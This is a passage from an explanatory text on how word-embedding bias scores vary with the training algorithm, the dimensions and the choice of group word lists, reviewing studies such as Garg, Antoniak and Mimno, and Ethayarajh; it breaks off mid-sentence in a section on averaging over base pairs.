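Retraining one algorithm on the same text shows how far a bias score moves by chance. Switching algorithms can move it further, since each has its own rules for turning co-occurrences into vectors. Researchers often switch by downloading another set of vectors, which usually changes the text, vocabulary and settings as well. It then takes some care to work out which change caused a difference in the score.

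### Why the same text gives different scores

If "nurse" occurs near "she" twice as often as chance predicts and near "he" half as often, the PMI values are 0.69 and −0.69, a gap of about 1.39. SGNS and GloVe vectors both have to reproduce this gap, since SGNS lowers the two values equally and GloVe's extra terms can absorb differences in word frequency. The SVD embeddings of Hamilton and colleagues set negative values to zero, so they start from a gap of 0.69 or less. Bias scores compare word vectors with each other rather than using the PMI values directly, so the score itself won't halve. But the SVD vectors are built from less information about words that occur together less often than chance predicts.

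The algorithms also weight rare pairs differently. SVD counts errors in every cell of the table equally, whether the pair occurred once or a million times. If a rare surname and "devious" would be expected to occur together 0.05 times by chance, but occur together once, their PMI is $\log 20$, or 3.0, which is a very high value to get from one sentence. GloVe gives such a pair little weight, and increases the weight with the count up to a ceiling. SGNS trains on a pair each time it occurs, so common pairs dominate training. These differences should matter most for surnames and unusual adjectives, and least for words like "she" and "teacher".

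The size of the context window matters too. A window of four words on either side pairs "she" with "nurse" in "she worked as a nurse", but not in "she had trained for years as a nurse", where they are seven words apart. Wide windows tend to capture the topic of a passage, while narrow ones tend to capture the grammatical role of a word.

The comparisons below also include two other algorithms. CBOW (continuous bag of words) is the second main form of word2vec and predicts a word from the words around it. FastText builds a word's vector from the vectors of its letter sequences, such as "app", "ppl" and "ple" for "apple", which helps with rare and misspelt words.

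### Why raw scores do not carry over

The number of dimensions alone can change the size of a bias score. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram vectors with different numbers of dimensions on the same sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles. They measured direct bias, here the average absolute cosine between a fixed list of professions and a gender direction. This average fell steeply towards zero as the number of dimensions increased. Cosines between randomly chosen words also fell, so they attribute the decline to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces rather than a loss of stereotypes.

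Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.16 for 25 dimensions and 0.046 for 300. Word vectors are not random directions, so their baseline is probably higher. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a direct bias of 0.08 for 327 professions in the 300-dimensional Google News vectors, but it is hard to tell whether that is large without a baseline.

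In these experiments, direct bias varied more with the training settings than with the choice of corpus, and more with the number of dimensions than with resampled word lists at a fixed dimension. Even whether Twitter or Wikipedia was more biased depended on the number of dimensions. The ranking of professions was more stable. It was unstable below 128 dimensions, but any two embeddings with 128 or more ranked the professions similarly.

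A score of zero doesn't have a fixed meaning either. For the relative norm distance, the squared distances from a target word $m$ to the two group vectors differ by

$$\lVert\vec m-\vec v_1\rVert^2-\lVert\vec m-\vec v_2\rVert^2=\left(\lVert\vec v_1\rVert^2-\lVert\vec v_2\rVert^2\right)-2\,\vec m\cdot(\vec v_1-\vec v_2).$$

The bracket is the same for every target word because it depends only on the lengths of the two group averages. An average is longer when the words in its group lie close together. Suppose the average for men has length 0.70 and the average for women 0.72. An occupation whose dot product with both is 0.15 then lies at a distance of 1.091 from men and 1.104 from women. Its score is −0.013, which leans towards men, although it is equally aligned with both. How tightly the group words cluster depends on the algorithm and the text, so this offset will differ between embeddings.

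### The census comparison in three embeddings

In their appendix, Garg and colleagues repeat the census comparison with two pretrained GloVe embeddings, one from Common Crawl and one from Wikipedia plus newswire. All three regressions use the same 66 occupations. In the table, the slope is the change in score per 100-point change in the gap between women's and men's percentages. The last column gives the share of women at which the fitted line predicts a score of zero. Both are calculated from the printed coefficients.

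| Embedding | $r^2$ | p | Slope | Intercept (95% interval) | Women's share at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News, word2vec | 0.499 | <0.001 | 0.073 | −0.012 (−0.021 to −0.002) | 58% |
| Common Crawl, GloVe | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.000 (−0.004 to 0.004) | 50% |
| Wikipedia and newswire, GloVe | 0.105 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.010 (0.002 to 0.018) | 27% |

The link has the same direction in all three embeddings and is statistically significant in each, but its strength varies. Women's share of an occupation accounts for half of the variation in the Google News scores but only about a tenth in the Wikipedia scores. Across 66 occupations, the correlation is 0.71 for Google News (approximate 95% interval 0.56 to 0.81), compared with 0.39 (0.16 to 0.57) and 0.32 (0.09 to 0.52) for the two GloVe embeddings. The two GloVe results are indistinguishable from each other, but the Google News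 result is distinguishable from both.

The intercepts undermine the stronger claim that the score matches the size of the census figure as well as its direction. Garg and colleagues see a sign of this match in the Google News vectors, where the line passes close to the origin. With the Wikipedia vectors, an occupation would count as neutral when only 27% of its workers are women, and one with equal numbers of women and men would seem to lean towards women. The uncertainty around these crossing points is large, but the Google News interval lies wholly below zero and the Wikipedia interval wholly above it.

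The word2vec vectors were trained on Google News and the GloVe vectors on Common Crawl, so this comparison can't show whether GloVe is worse than word2vec at picking up occupational stereotypes. The difference could come from the text, since news articles may mention the gender of workers more often than web pages do.

### SGNS and SVD on the same historical text

The historical data allow a cleaner test because Hamilton and colleagues trained both SVD and SGNS embeddings on the text of each decade. In their appendix, Garg and colleagues repeat the occupation analysis with the SVD vectors. The last three rows of the table give the score that a decade's fitted line predicts for an occupation with as many women as men.

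| | SGNS | SVD |
|---|---|---|
| $r^2$, all decades pooled | 0.236 | 0.292 |
| $r^2$ with a separate term for each decade | 0.298 | 0.353 |
| Lowest $r^2$ in one decade | 0.123 (1990s) | 0.200 (1920s) |
| Highest $r^2$ in one decade | 0.287 (1930s) | 0.370 (1970s) |
| Score at equal numbers, 1950s | −0.049 | −0.066 |
| Score at equal numbers, 1960s | −0.043 | −0.073 |
| Score at equal numbers, 1990s | −0.028 | −0.044 |

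The link with the census is significant in every decade with both algorithms, and SVD gives the higher $r^2$ in seven of the nine. This is good evidence that the link does not depend on SGNS. However, the differences between decades do depend on the algorithm. The 1970s have the second-lowest $r^2$ with SGNS and the highest with SVD, and the rank correlation between the two sets of nine values is −0.23. Results from one algorithm are therefore not enough to conclude that books of the 1970s reflected the labour market unusually well or badly.

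With both SGNS and SVD, the average occupation bias moves closer to neutral over the last decades of the century. The decline also appears in the scores at equal numbers of women and men, so women's entry into the listed jobs can't explain all of it. The timing is less certain, because these scores are lowest in the 1950s with SGNS and in the 1960s with SVD. The sharpest break in the adjective scores also comes a decade later with SVD.

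In these vectors, a negative score is even weaker evidence than in the modern embeddings that a job was associated with men more than other jobs were. On the pooled line for SGNS, an occupation done only by women would still score about −0.013, and on the line for SVD about −0.026. Some occupations, such as nurse, do score above zero.

SVD could reasonably have been the main analysis. *Diachronic semantic change in language*, a study of how fast words change their meaning, used SVD because it had done consistently well in Hamilton and colleagues' tests on known shifts of meaning, both in Google's book data and in COHA. Word2vec had done poorly on at least one of the two. Those tests concern changes of meaning, not bias, but they show that SVD is a serious alternative, which makes the agreement on occupations more valuable.

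For adjectives, the outside measure is two surveys, from 1977 and 1990, in which people rated how strongly they associated each word with men or women. Garg and colleagues compare the ratings of 230 adjectives with the scores from the matching decade. The appendix gives each $r^2$ in both a regression table and a figure caption, and the two values don't always match.

| Vectors | $r^2$ in regression table | $r^2$ in caption |
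|---|---|---|
| SGNS, 1970s | 0.062 | 0.095 |
| SGNS, 1990s | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| SVD, 1970s | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| SVD, 1990s | 0.116 | 0.116 |

The mismatch for the 1990s SGNS vectors has a harmless explanation. The regression includes word frequency as a second predictor, and dropping it would lower $r^2$ from 0.095 to 0.086, the figure in the caption. For the 1970s, dropping it would change almost nothing, so the 0.095 in that caption looks like a slip. The main text repeats that figure, giving an $r^2$ of at least 0.095 for both decades. It also gives intercept intervals for the 1970s and the 1990s, but these match the appendix tables for SGNS and SVD, both for the 1990s.

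If the regression tables are right, survey ratings and word frequency together account for only 6% of the variation in the 1970s SGNS scores, about half as much as for the SVD scores. The link is positive and significant in all four cases, but weak. The study relies on adjectives for its claims about changing attitudes.

### Association tests across algorithms, corpora and languages

The widest comparison for WEAT is in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, where Anne Lauscher and Goran Glavaš ran the original tests on vectors from several algorithms, texts and languages. The table shows five of the ten tests. The first three columns of effect sizes are for different algorithms trained on the same text (English Wikipedia), and the last two are for GloVe trained on other texts. An asterisk marks effects that are not significant at the 5% level.

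| Test | CBOW | GloVe | fastText | GloVe, Common Crawl | GloVe, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Male and female names; career and family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics and arts; male and female | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.1 | −0.2* |
| European- and African-American names; pleasant and unpleasant | −0.36* | 1.40 | −0.18* | 1.4 | 1.2 |
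| Older and younger people's names; pleasant and unpleasant | 0.09* | 1.17 | −0.61* | 1.3 | 0.8* |

The career and family test gives almost the same result with every algorithm, but the racial bias test does not. With GloVe, European-American names lie much closer to pleasant words in all three texts. With CBOW or fastText on Wikipedia, this effect disappears. The two other versions of the test, which use slightly different lists, show the same pattern. The algorithm therefore matters more than the text for this finding. The text matters more for the mathematics and arts test, because the algorithms agree closely on Wikipedia but the effect vanishes in tweets.

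Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText is less prone to some biases because it also uses the spelling of words. That can't be the whole explanation, because CBOW ignores spelling and gives the same null result. Many of the names are rare, and the algorithms' weighting rules differ most for rare words, so those rules seem a more promising place to look. Whatever the cause, a researcher would report a strong racial bias in Wikipedia using only GloVe, but none using only CBOW.

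A fourth algorithm, Dict2vec, adds dictionary definitions to the training text. It gave effects of 1.30 or more on all five tests its vocabulary covered, even though definitions might be expected to dilute stereotypes.

The comparison of languages uses fastText vectors from seven Wikipedias and translated word lists. The career and family test again holds up in all seven languages, with effects between 1.59 in German and 1.87 in Russian. The mathematics and arts test gives 1.30 in English, 1.47 in Spanish and −0.88 in Turkish, and is not significant in German, Croatian or Russian. (The Turkish average in the paper doesn't match the six printed scores, so one of these numbers may be a misprint.) Low scores don't necessarily mean that a language community has weaker stereotypes, because the Croatian and Turkish Wikipedias are the smallest of the seven and translation changes the word lists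 as well as the language. The low German effects are harder to explain this way, since the German Wikipedia is the second largest.

### Ranking embeddings by bias

If raw scores are not comparable, one could instead rank embeddings by how biased they are. *WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez, 2020) presents a framework for such rankings and applies it to seven pretrained embeddings. It uses 25 combinations of word lists (7 for gender, 9 for ethnicity and 9 for religion) and four measures: the WEAT statistic, the WEAT effect size, the relative norm distance, and relative negative sentiment bias. The last of these trains a classifier to tell negative words from positive ones and checks how evenly the classifier spreads its negative predictions over the words for each group.

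Badilla and colleagues conclude that the measures give similar rankings for gender but much less similar ones for ethnicity and religion. The rank correlation between the WEAT statistic and the relative norm distance, calculated from their results, is 0.61 for gender, 0.32 for ethnicity and −0.25 for religion. With only seven embeddings, even 0.61 could be due to chance. On ethnicity, LexVec, an embedding trained on Common Crawl, is the second least biased of the seven by either version of WEAT but the most biased by the other two measures.

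The relative norm distance ranks the seven embeddings in exactly the same order for gender and ethnicity, and in nearly the same order for religion. That is suspicious, since the three sets of word lists are meant to measure different things. Vector length is a likely cause, because the definition in *WEFE* doesn't include the scaling to length 1 that Garg and colleagues use. Without that scaling, embeddings with long vectors tend to get large scores whatever the words are.

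The seven embeddings include both the original Google News vectors and a version from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed a gender direction. The treated version has far less ethnic bias when measured by relative norm distance (0.03 against 0.15), although the treatment wasn't aimed at ethnicity. The WEAT statistic is almost the same for both versions, at 0.52 and 0.53. A change in vector length would produce this pattern, unlike a real fall in ethnic bias.

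The ranking also can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the text, because nearly every embedding was trained on a different corpus. A researcher can't use general quality as a tie-breaker either, because Badilla and colleagues found no clear relation between an embedding's rank on bias and its rank on a benchmark of word similarity and analogies.

### Comparisons from 2026

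In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled test. They trained separate embeddings on 2018 tweets for each of the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., using skip-gram, CBOW, GloVe and fastText with the same window, number of dimensions and frequency cut-off. They then related the gender lean of a list of words in each region to an official statistic.

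Words about threats lean more towards women in states where women earn less relative to men. The $r^2$ for this link is 0.61 with skip-gram, 0.38 with fastText, 0.37 with CBOW and 0.30 with GloVe. Words about crime lean more towards women in states where fewer legislators are women, with $r^2$ ranging from 0.17 (fastText) to 0.49 (skip-gram). The link between words about science and technology and women's share of degrees in mathematics and computing has an $r^2$ between 0.26 and 0.30 with all four algorithms. All twelve links have the same sign across algorithms, but their strength varies by a factor of up to almost three.

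Skip-gram's apparent advantage calls for some caution because all the other experiments used it, and the comparison covers only three pairs of word list and statistic that were already known to correlate. Friedman and colleagues also used all the regions to select the words in each list, which raises the values. The algorithms' agreement in sign is more convincing than their ranking.

Algorithms can also agree because of how a bias measure is defined. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, took GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors and removed the main directions along which pairs like "he" and "she" differ. Removing the first direction reduced direct bias to nearly zero in all three, which they interpret as a general property of word embeddings. But direct bias is a word's projection on the gender direction, so removing that direction eliminates it almost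 by definition, whatever the algorithm. WEAT scores, which are not bound to fall in this way, fell more slowly, sometimes rose again as they removed further directions, and changed differently in each embedding.

A result can also replicate statistically while its interpretation changes. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) examines whether a rater's race affects how a text's meaning relates to its hate-speech rating. The effect remained highly significant when the study repeated its analysis with GloVe vectors from Common Crawl, but the words that seemed to account for it changed. Lists of the "most female" or "most Asian" adjectives also depend on the neighbourhoods of single words and could change in the same way, so a significant overall result in a second embedding does not confirm them.

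### What to hold fixed and what to compare

To isolate the effect of an algorithm, a researcher has to train each one on the same text, with the same preprocessing, vocabulary cut-off, window and number of dimensions. Published settings vary too much for researchers to rely on convention. According to *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, a standard setup has 300 dimensions, a window of four words on either side and at least 500 occurrences per word. Friedman and colleagues used 200 dimensions, a window of ten and a minimum of five occurrences. Even with the same settings, the comparison is imperfect because the algorithms discount distant context words differently.

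The word lists and the formula should also stay fixed, and every vector should have length 1 if the formula uses distances. A word missing from one vocabulary has to be removed from all the comparisons. Several training runs per algorithm are needed to tell a difference between algorithms from run-to-run noise.

The simplest comparison is whether a difference or a slope has the same sign in each embedding. The sign of a single word's score is less reliable because the zero point moves between embeddings. "Engineer" can be closer to men than "nurse" is in both embeddings, even if its own score is negative in only one. Subtracting the average score of all the target words from each score removes a common offset, but it also removes any real lean toward one gender that the occupations share. For a list of words, a rank correlation between the scores from two algorithms shows whether they put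 the words in a similar order.

When there is an outside measure such as the census, the standardised slope is

$$\beta=b\,\frac{s_x}{s_y},$$

where $b$ is the raw slope, $s_x$ the standard deviation of the outside measure and $s_y$ that of the bias scores. With a single predictor it equals the correlation. In the census comparison, the raw slope is steeper for Wikipedia than for Common Crawl (0.022 against 0.014), but the standardised slope is lower (0.32 against 0.39). The raw figures would suggest that Wikipedia follows the labour market more closely, when its scores are only more spread out. Since both embeddings score the same occupations, the right test of a difference is to resample the occupations, recompute both slopes each time, and look at the interval for the gap between them.

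If the sign of the effect changes with the algorithm, as it does for the racial names in Wikipedia, a majority vote among algorithms won't help much, because several of them may share the same weakness. It is better to go back to the co-occurrence counts. Borenstein's study of Caribbean newspapers uses PMI, which requires no embedding, alongside WEAT to measure how strongly words are linked with each gender and race. PMI is noisy for rare words, and it misses associations between words that share contexts but don't occur together. But if the names and the pleasant words hardly ever occur together in the text, researchers must find some other explanation for an effect that appears with only one algorithm before they can call it a stereotype.

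## Changing the words that stand for a group

The comparisons so far kept the word lists fixed and changed the vectors. A researcher can also keep the vectors and change the group words, which takes seconds and requires no training. For example, "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", "mother" and "father", or a list that combines these pairs can all represent women and men. If they all captured the same contrast, the choice would hardly affect the results.

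### One base pair at a time

Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions in the Google News vectors with ten base pairs, both taken from the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The pairs were she and he, her and his, woman and man, Mary and John, herself and himself, daughter and son, mother and father, gal and guy, girl and boy, and female and male. For each score they recorded the direction, towards women or towards men, and measured how well the ten pairs agreed with Fleiss' kappa:

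$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two pairs agree on average, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 if the pairs agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

Kappa for agreement between base pairs was 0.45 for the cosine association, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbourhood bias metric. If half of all scores fall in each direction, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.45 means that two base pairs give the same direction for just over 72% of professions, and a kappa of 0.29 means they do so for about 65%. Only about a quarter of the professions kept the same direction under all ten pairs with the cosine association or RIPA, and fewer than 15% did with the neighbourhood metric.

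RIPA places "surgeon" nearer to men when the word pair is "she" and "he", but nearer to women when the pair is "woman" and "man", and such reversals are not rare. The reversal for "surgeon" may occur because journalists mention a surgeon's gender mainly when they think it unexpected, as in "woman surgeon", whereas pronouns follow the gender of whoever the article is about. Both patterns are real features of the text, but only pronoun use is much of a guide to the gender of surgeons themselves.

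The size of the scores changed too. Zhang and colleagues counted a change as relevant if it exceeded one standard deviation of the scores of about 48,000 common words, which is 0.053 for the cosine association. On average, 66% of switches between base pairs produced a relevant change with RIPA, 69% with the cosine association and 71% with the neighbourhood metric. This threshold is low for professions, so the percentages make the changes look more serious than they are. The scores of the common words were roughly normally distributed, and two scores drawn at random from a normal distribution differ by more than one standard deviation only 48% of the time. Professions must therefore have more extreme scores than ordinary words. For example, a profession whose score falls from 0.25 to 0.15 exceeds the threshold but still leans clearly towards women.

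Capitalising the words can also change the results. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each pair with its capitalised form, such as She and He, the average kappa between the two forms was only about 0.4. For gal and guy with the cosine association it was 0.03, barely better than chance, perhaps because "Guy" is also a first name. For she and he, agreement was highest under RIPA, at 0.80.

### Why similar pairs disagree

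For vectors of length 1, the cosine association of a word $w$ with a base pair $(x,y)$ is $\vec w\cdot(\vec x-\vec y)$. Its sign depends on which side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to $\vec x-\vec y$ the word lies. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference vectors of their ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other. That is very high compared with the difference vectors of random word pairs, which average 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The ten pairs clearly have something in common, presumably gender.

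Two difference vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. If a word vector points in a random direction, two planes at an angle $\theta$ put it on opposite sides with probability $\theta/180°$, which is one third for 60 degrees. Two-thirds agreement against a chance level of one half gives a kappa of 0.33. The observed kappa of 0.45 is somewhat higher, but an angle this wide makes frequent reversals unavoidable, especially for words near the middle. Consistent with this, pairs with more similar difference vectors agreed on more professions.

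Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that RIPA is robust to the choice of base pair as long as the pairs have roughly the same difference vector, and that using king and queen instead of man and woman would have a negligible effect. When Zhang and colleagues made this switch in the calculation above, 91 of the 320 professions (28%) changed direction. The mathematical argument holds for identical difference vectors, but real ones differ too much for it to apply.

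RIPA and the cosine association agreed with a kappa of 0.83 when they used the same word pair. The choice of pair therefore affects the result more than the choice between these two formulas.

### Where published lists come from

Most studies use lists rather than single pairs of words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word sets from 18 highly cited papers on bias and traced where the sets came from. The sets include target words as well as group words.

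| Source of the words | Papers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus under study | 7 | Unintended words get in unless someone cleans the list |
| Earlier studies of bias | 7 | Words may be rare or have other meanings in the new corpus |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Earlier validation may not carry over to text |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 | Researchers may not notice their own biases |
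| Dictionaries and lexicons | 3 | Earlier tests may not hold in a new domain |
| Crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes can enter the list |
| Official population data | 2 | Mostly American, and tied to official categories |

Some word lists include the association they are meant to help measure. A crowd-checked list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so if a study used it to test whether housework is associated with women, part of any association it found would come from those two words. The "unpleasant" words that Caliskan and colleagues took from psychology include "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", which may occur more often near words for some groups for reasons unrelated to anyone's attitude. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", which are themselves stereotypes.

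Researchers often documented their word lists poorly. Antoniak and Mimno found lists that existed only in code, lists that differed between two sources for the same project, and one paper whose full list they couldn't find. Without the list, other researchers can't check whether a finding depends on it.

They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained SGNS vectors on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and of history and biography books. They then took six published lists of words for women and computed the cosine similarity between each list and the average of the "unpleasant" words. With some lists the two genres did not differ significantly, while with others the gap was much larger. The scores for romance were similar across lists, but those for history and biography varied widely. The scholar could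 therefore report a difference between the genres or no difference, depending on the list.

The six lists are not equally good. One consists of occupations stereotyped as female, such as "nanny" and "secretary", and another contains "witch", "widow" and "nun" but no pronouns. Some of the spread may come from these two lists. The example also measures how close words for women are to unpleasant words without subtracting the same figure for men. Anything that brings all words for people closer to unpleasant words, such as books about wars, therefore affects the score. A bias score that compares two groups would remove some of this effect. The example is a good reason to try several lists, but it doesn't show how much a typical bias score varies.

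### Whether two lists can be told apart

A list can also fail because it hardly differs from the list for the other group. Antoniak and Mimno propose a check that they call coherence. One subtracts the average vector of one list from that of the other and ranks the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity to the result. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the average ranks of the words in the two lists, then

$$\text{coherence}=|R_1-R_2|,$$

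rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In Wikipedia text, the career and family words of Caliskan and colleagues score 0.93, and their lists of mostly family words for women and men score 0.91. Another published pair of gender lists, with words like "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches", scores only 0.38.

Low coherence is a good reason to reject a pair of lists, but high coherence is a weak reason to accept one, because it shows that the lists differ without showing that they differ in gender or ethnicity. The check calculates the direction from the same words it then has to separate. For vectors of length 1, the average dot product with this direction is always higher for the first list than for the second, by exactly the squared length of the difference between the lists' average vectors. Even random lists can score almost perfectly. In *New York Times* text, "mile, miles, yards, yard, feet"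 against "example, instance, purposes, explanation, shorthand" scores 1.000 after rounding.

In a related experiment, Antoniak and Mimno generated many artificial lists, each consisting of a random noun and its four nearest neighbours. They paired the lists and measured how much of the variation in the differences between paired words the first principal component explains. The more similar two lists were, the less it explained. The correlation was −0.67 in Wikipedia text, so similarity accounts for a little under half of the variation in how well the method works. When two lists are similar, the consistent difference between them is small compared with the quirks of the individual words.

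The study highlights two pairs of published word lists that represent Black and White people, one made of first names and the other of roles. The role lists explain more variation, but the roles for Black people are "slave", "musician", "runner", "criminal" and "homeless", while those for White people include "manager" and "executive". The role lists are better separated because they are made of stereotypes, so a researcher who chose lists by explained variance could end up with the worse pair.

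### Changing the partners

Some methods need matched pairs, and then it matters which word goes with which. For methods that only average, it makes no difference, because

$$\sum_i\left(\vec x_i-\vec y_{\pi(i)}\right)=\sum_i\vec x_i-\sum_i\vec y_i$$

for any re-pairing $\pi$. The relative norm distance of Garg and colleagues and the cosine association with whole lists are therefore immune. RIPA with several pairs and the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues are not, since both use the first principal component. If "he" goes with "she" and "father" with "mother", each difference is mostly about gender. If "he" goes with "mother", the difference also contains the contrast between a pronoun and a family word, and such contrasts can outweigh gender.

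In 8,888 *New York Times* articles from spring 2016, Antoniak and Mimno found that the original ten gender pairs produced one dominant component. One end included "herself", "her" and "she", and the other included "himself" and "his", along with "baseball" and "pitching". After they shuffled the pairs, no single component dominated, and "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" all appeared at the same end. The direction then seems to represent family rather than gender.

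Pairs for social class showed the opposite result, with shuffled pairs explaining more variance than obvious ones such as richest and poorest. For surnames, the order made no significant difference. The error bars in these experiments come from bootstrap samples of the text, but the appendix lists only one or two shuffled orders for each set. The shuffled order used to measure explained variance for the gender pairs still matches mother with father and female with male. The results show that pairing can matter, but not how much it matters across all possible orders.

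### The reproduction

Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam (2022) repeated the study in *[Re] Badder Seeds*. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt it from the paper and emails with Antoniak. They used the same texts and algorithm, so their work is more a check on the calculations than a test on new material.

Most results held. Lists for women again varied greatly in their similarity to unpleasantness, and shuffling the gender pairs again made the gender direction less clear. In the *New York Times* vectors, "she" and "his" were next to each other at the same end of the shuffled direction. In some cases, however, shuffled pairs produced a stronger first component than ordered ones.

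Van der Togt and colleagues found a negative correlation between the similarity of two lists and explained variance in the Wikipedia and *New York Times* texts, but in the two Goodreads collections it was almost absent or slightly positive. Antoniak and Mimno had reported similar trends in their other corpora. Text preparation may explain the difference, because the Amsterdam team couldn't reproduce the original vocabulary sizes (228,318 words for Wikipedia instead of 546,828), and their software let some names into lists that should have held only common nouns. The correlation of −0.67 comes from one corpus and doesn't hold generally. The link between similarity and low coherence appeared in all four texts.

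### Steering an association test

The lists in these studies came from researchers trying to measure bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues examined what someone could do by choosing words to get a particular result. They proved that with one target word in each set, WEAT always gives the largest possible effect, as with "nurse" and "engineer" in the earlier toy example.

If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the cosine associations of the two target words with the gender words, their standard deviation is half the distance between them, so

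$$d=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{(s_1-s_2)^2/4}}=\pm 2.$$

The size of the difference cancels out, leaving only its sign. Anyone who wants a particular result therefore only needs to find gender words that give the right sign. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' example, the target words are "door" and "curtain".

| Gender words | Test statistic | Effect size | p | Reported outcome for "door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
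| masculine; feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | More associated with men |
| girlish; boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| woman; man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | More associated with women |

The first and last rows contradict each other, though each has a maximal effect and an apparently perfect p-value. The middle row agrees with the first, since a negative score means that "door" is closer to "boyish" than "curtain" is. It counts as inconclusive only because "girlish" comes first. If "boyish" came first, the statistic would be 0.042, the effect size 2 and the p-value 0.

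The p-values follow from the way the test works. WEAT redistributes the target words between two sets of equal size in every possible way and calculates how often the statistic exceeds the observed one. George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, define the p-value with a strict "greater than". Two target words allow only two arrangements, the observed one and its reverse. If the observed statistic is positive, the reverse is negative and doesn't exceed it, so $p=0$. If the observed statistic is negative, the reverse exceeds it, so $p=0.5$. George and colleagues treat the p-value as a measure of how cleanly the association separates the two sets of target words, not as a measure of statistical significance.

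Longer lists of target words remove the problem, but longer lists of gender words don't, because $s_1$ and $s_2$ remain single numbers. With eight target words in each set there are 12,870 arrangements, and the effect size reaches 2 only if all the words within each set have the same score. Caliskan and colleagues took sets of this kind from earlier psychological studies, so the proof doesn't show that their results came from steering. It does show that a maximal effect with a tiny p-value doesn't rule out a bad choice of words. The sign of the statistic can still depend on the gender words, however many target words there are.

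### Surnames and religions

Garg and colleagues took their surnames for ethnic groups from a breakdown of American surnames by ethnicity on the news site FiveThirtyEight. For each group, they listed the 50 surnames with the highest share of bearers in the group, among the country's 5,000 most common surnames, and the 50 surnames with the most bearers in the group. From these candidates, they kept the 20 that were most frequent in the historical vectors and met a minimum number of occurrences in every period.

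The last step ensures that the vectors have enough text behind them, but it favours names that were already common in books in 1910. For Black Americans, the procedure failed. The catalogue of Antoniak and Mimno includes the resulting list, which shares 19 of its 20 names with the White list. The only difference is that one has Howard and the other Nelson. Since the group vectors are averages, the 19 shared names cancel out:

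$$\vec v_{\text{Black}}-\vec v_{\text{White}}=\frac{\vec v_{\text{howard}}-\vec v_{\text{nelson}}}{20}.$$

Any score comparing Black and White Americans would have measured whether a word was closer to "Howard" or to "Nelson". The coherence of the two lists is 0.05, the lowest that Antoniak and Mimno report. Leaving Black Americans out was right, but it means that a study of a century of American ethnic stereotypes omits the group most central to that history. First names such as "Jamel" and "Lakisha", which Caliskan and colleagues used, separate the groups better but would be of little use with books from 1910.

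The Asian list has less obvious problems. Fifteen of its 20 names also appear in the separate list of Chinese surnames that Garg and colleagues use elsewhere. The other five, Cho, Kim, Shah, Khan and Singh, are Korean or South Asian, and none of the 20 is distinctively Japanese, Filipino or Vietnamese. Garg and colleagues report that words for outsiders, such as "barbaric" and "cruel", became steadily less associated with Asians except around the Second World War. Because the list has no distinctively Japanese names, hostility towards Japan could explain this exception only by affecting the contexts in which Chinese and other listed names appeared.

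Surnames also can't distinguish Asian Americans from people in Asia. A 1910 book that mentions a Mr Wang may be about Shanghai rather than San Francisco, and Google Books includes some works from outside the United States. Several names have other meanings too, particularly because the vectors ignore capital letters. "Shah" is a royal title, "hong" is half of "Hong Kong", "tang" is a dynasty and a flavour, and "castro" in the Hispanic list must often refer to Fidel Castro in later decades. In their appendix, Garg and colleagues show that the names in each list stay about equally close together over time, and conclude that the quality of the group vectors doesn't explain the trends. This rules out one kind of error, but the names can stay equally close together while the people they refer to change.

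A surname list can represent how texts write about people with those names. A trend in that writing may well reflect a change in stereotypes, but it may also reflect a change in which people the texts mention, such as more scientists and fewer emperors.

The religious lists have a different weakness. To measure how the *New York Times* associated Islam with terrorism, Garg and colleagues compared 18 words for Islam with 15 for Christianity. The Islamic list includes "emir", "sultan", "sheik" and "ayatollah", which are titles that political leaders hold or can hold. The Christian list has no titles for rulers or clergy and consists mostly of words about belief and worship, such as "baptism", "salvation" and "gospel". The terrorism list includes "war", "military", "revolution" and "overthrow", which would probably occur near mentions of political leaders of any religion. Part of the measured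 gap could therefore reflect the difference between political and devotional words. A fairer comparison would use matched words, such as "mosque" and "church" or "imam" and "priest". This objection applies less to the increases after the attacks of 1993 and 2001, because the lists are the same before and after.

### Whether averaging solves the problem

The results for single base pairs don't apply directly to studies that average over many words, since errors specific to one pair can cancel out. Du and colleagues tested this for 23 gender pairs with Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well the items of a questionnaire fit together. The base pairs take the place of the questions, and the target words take the place of the people who answer them:

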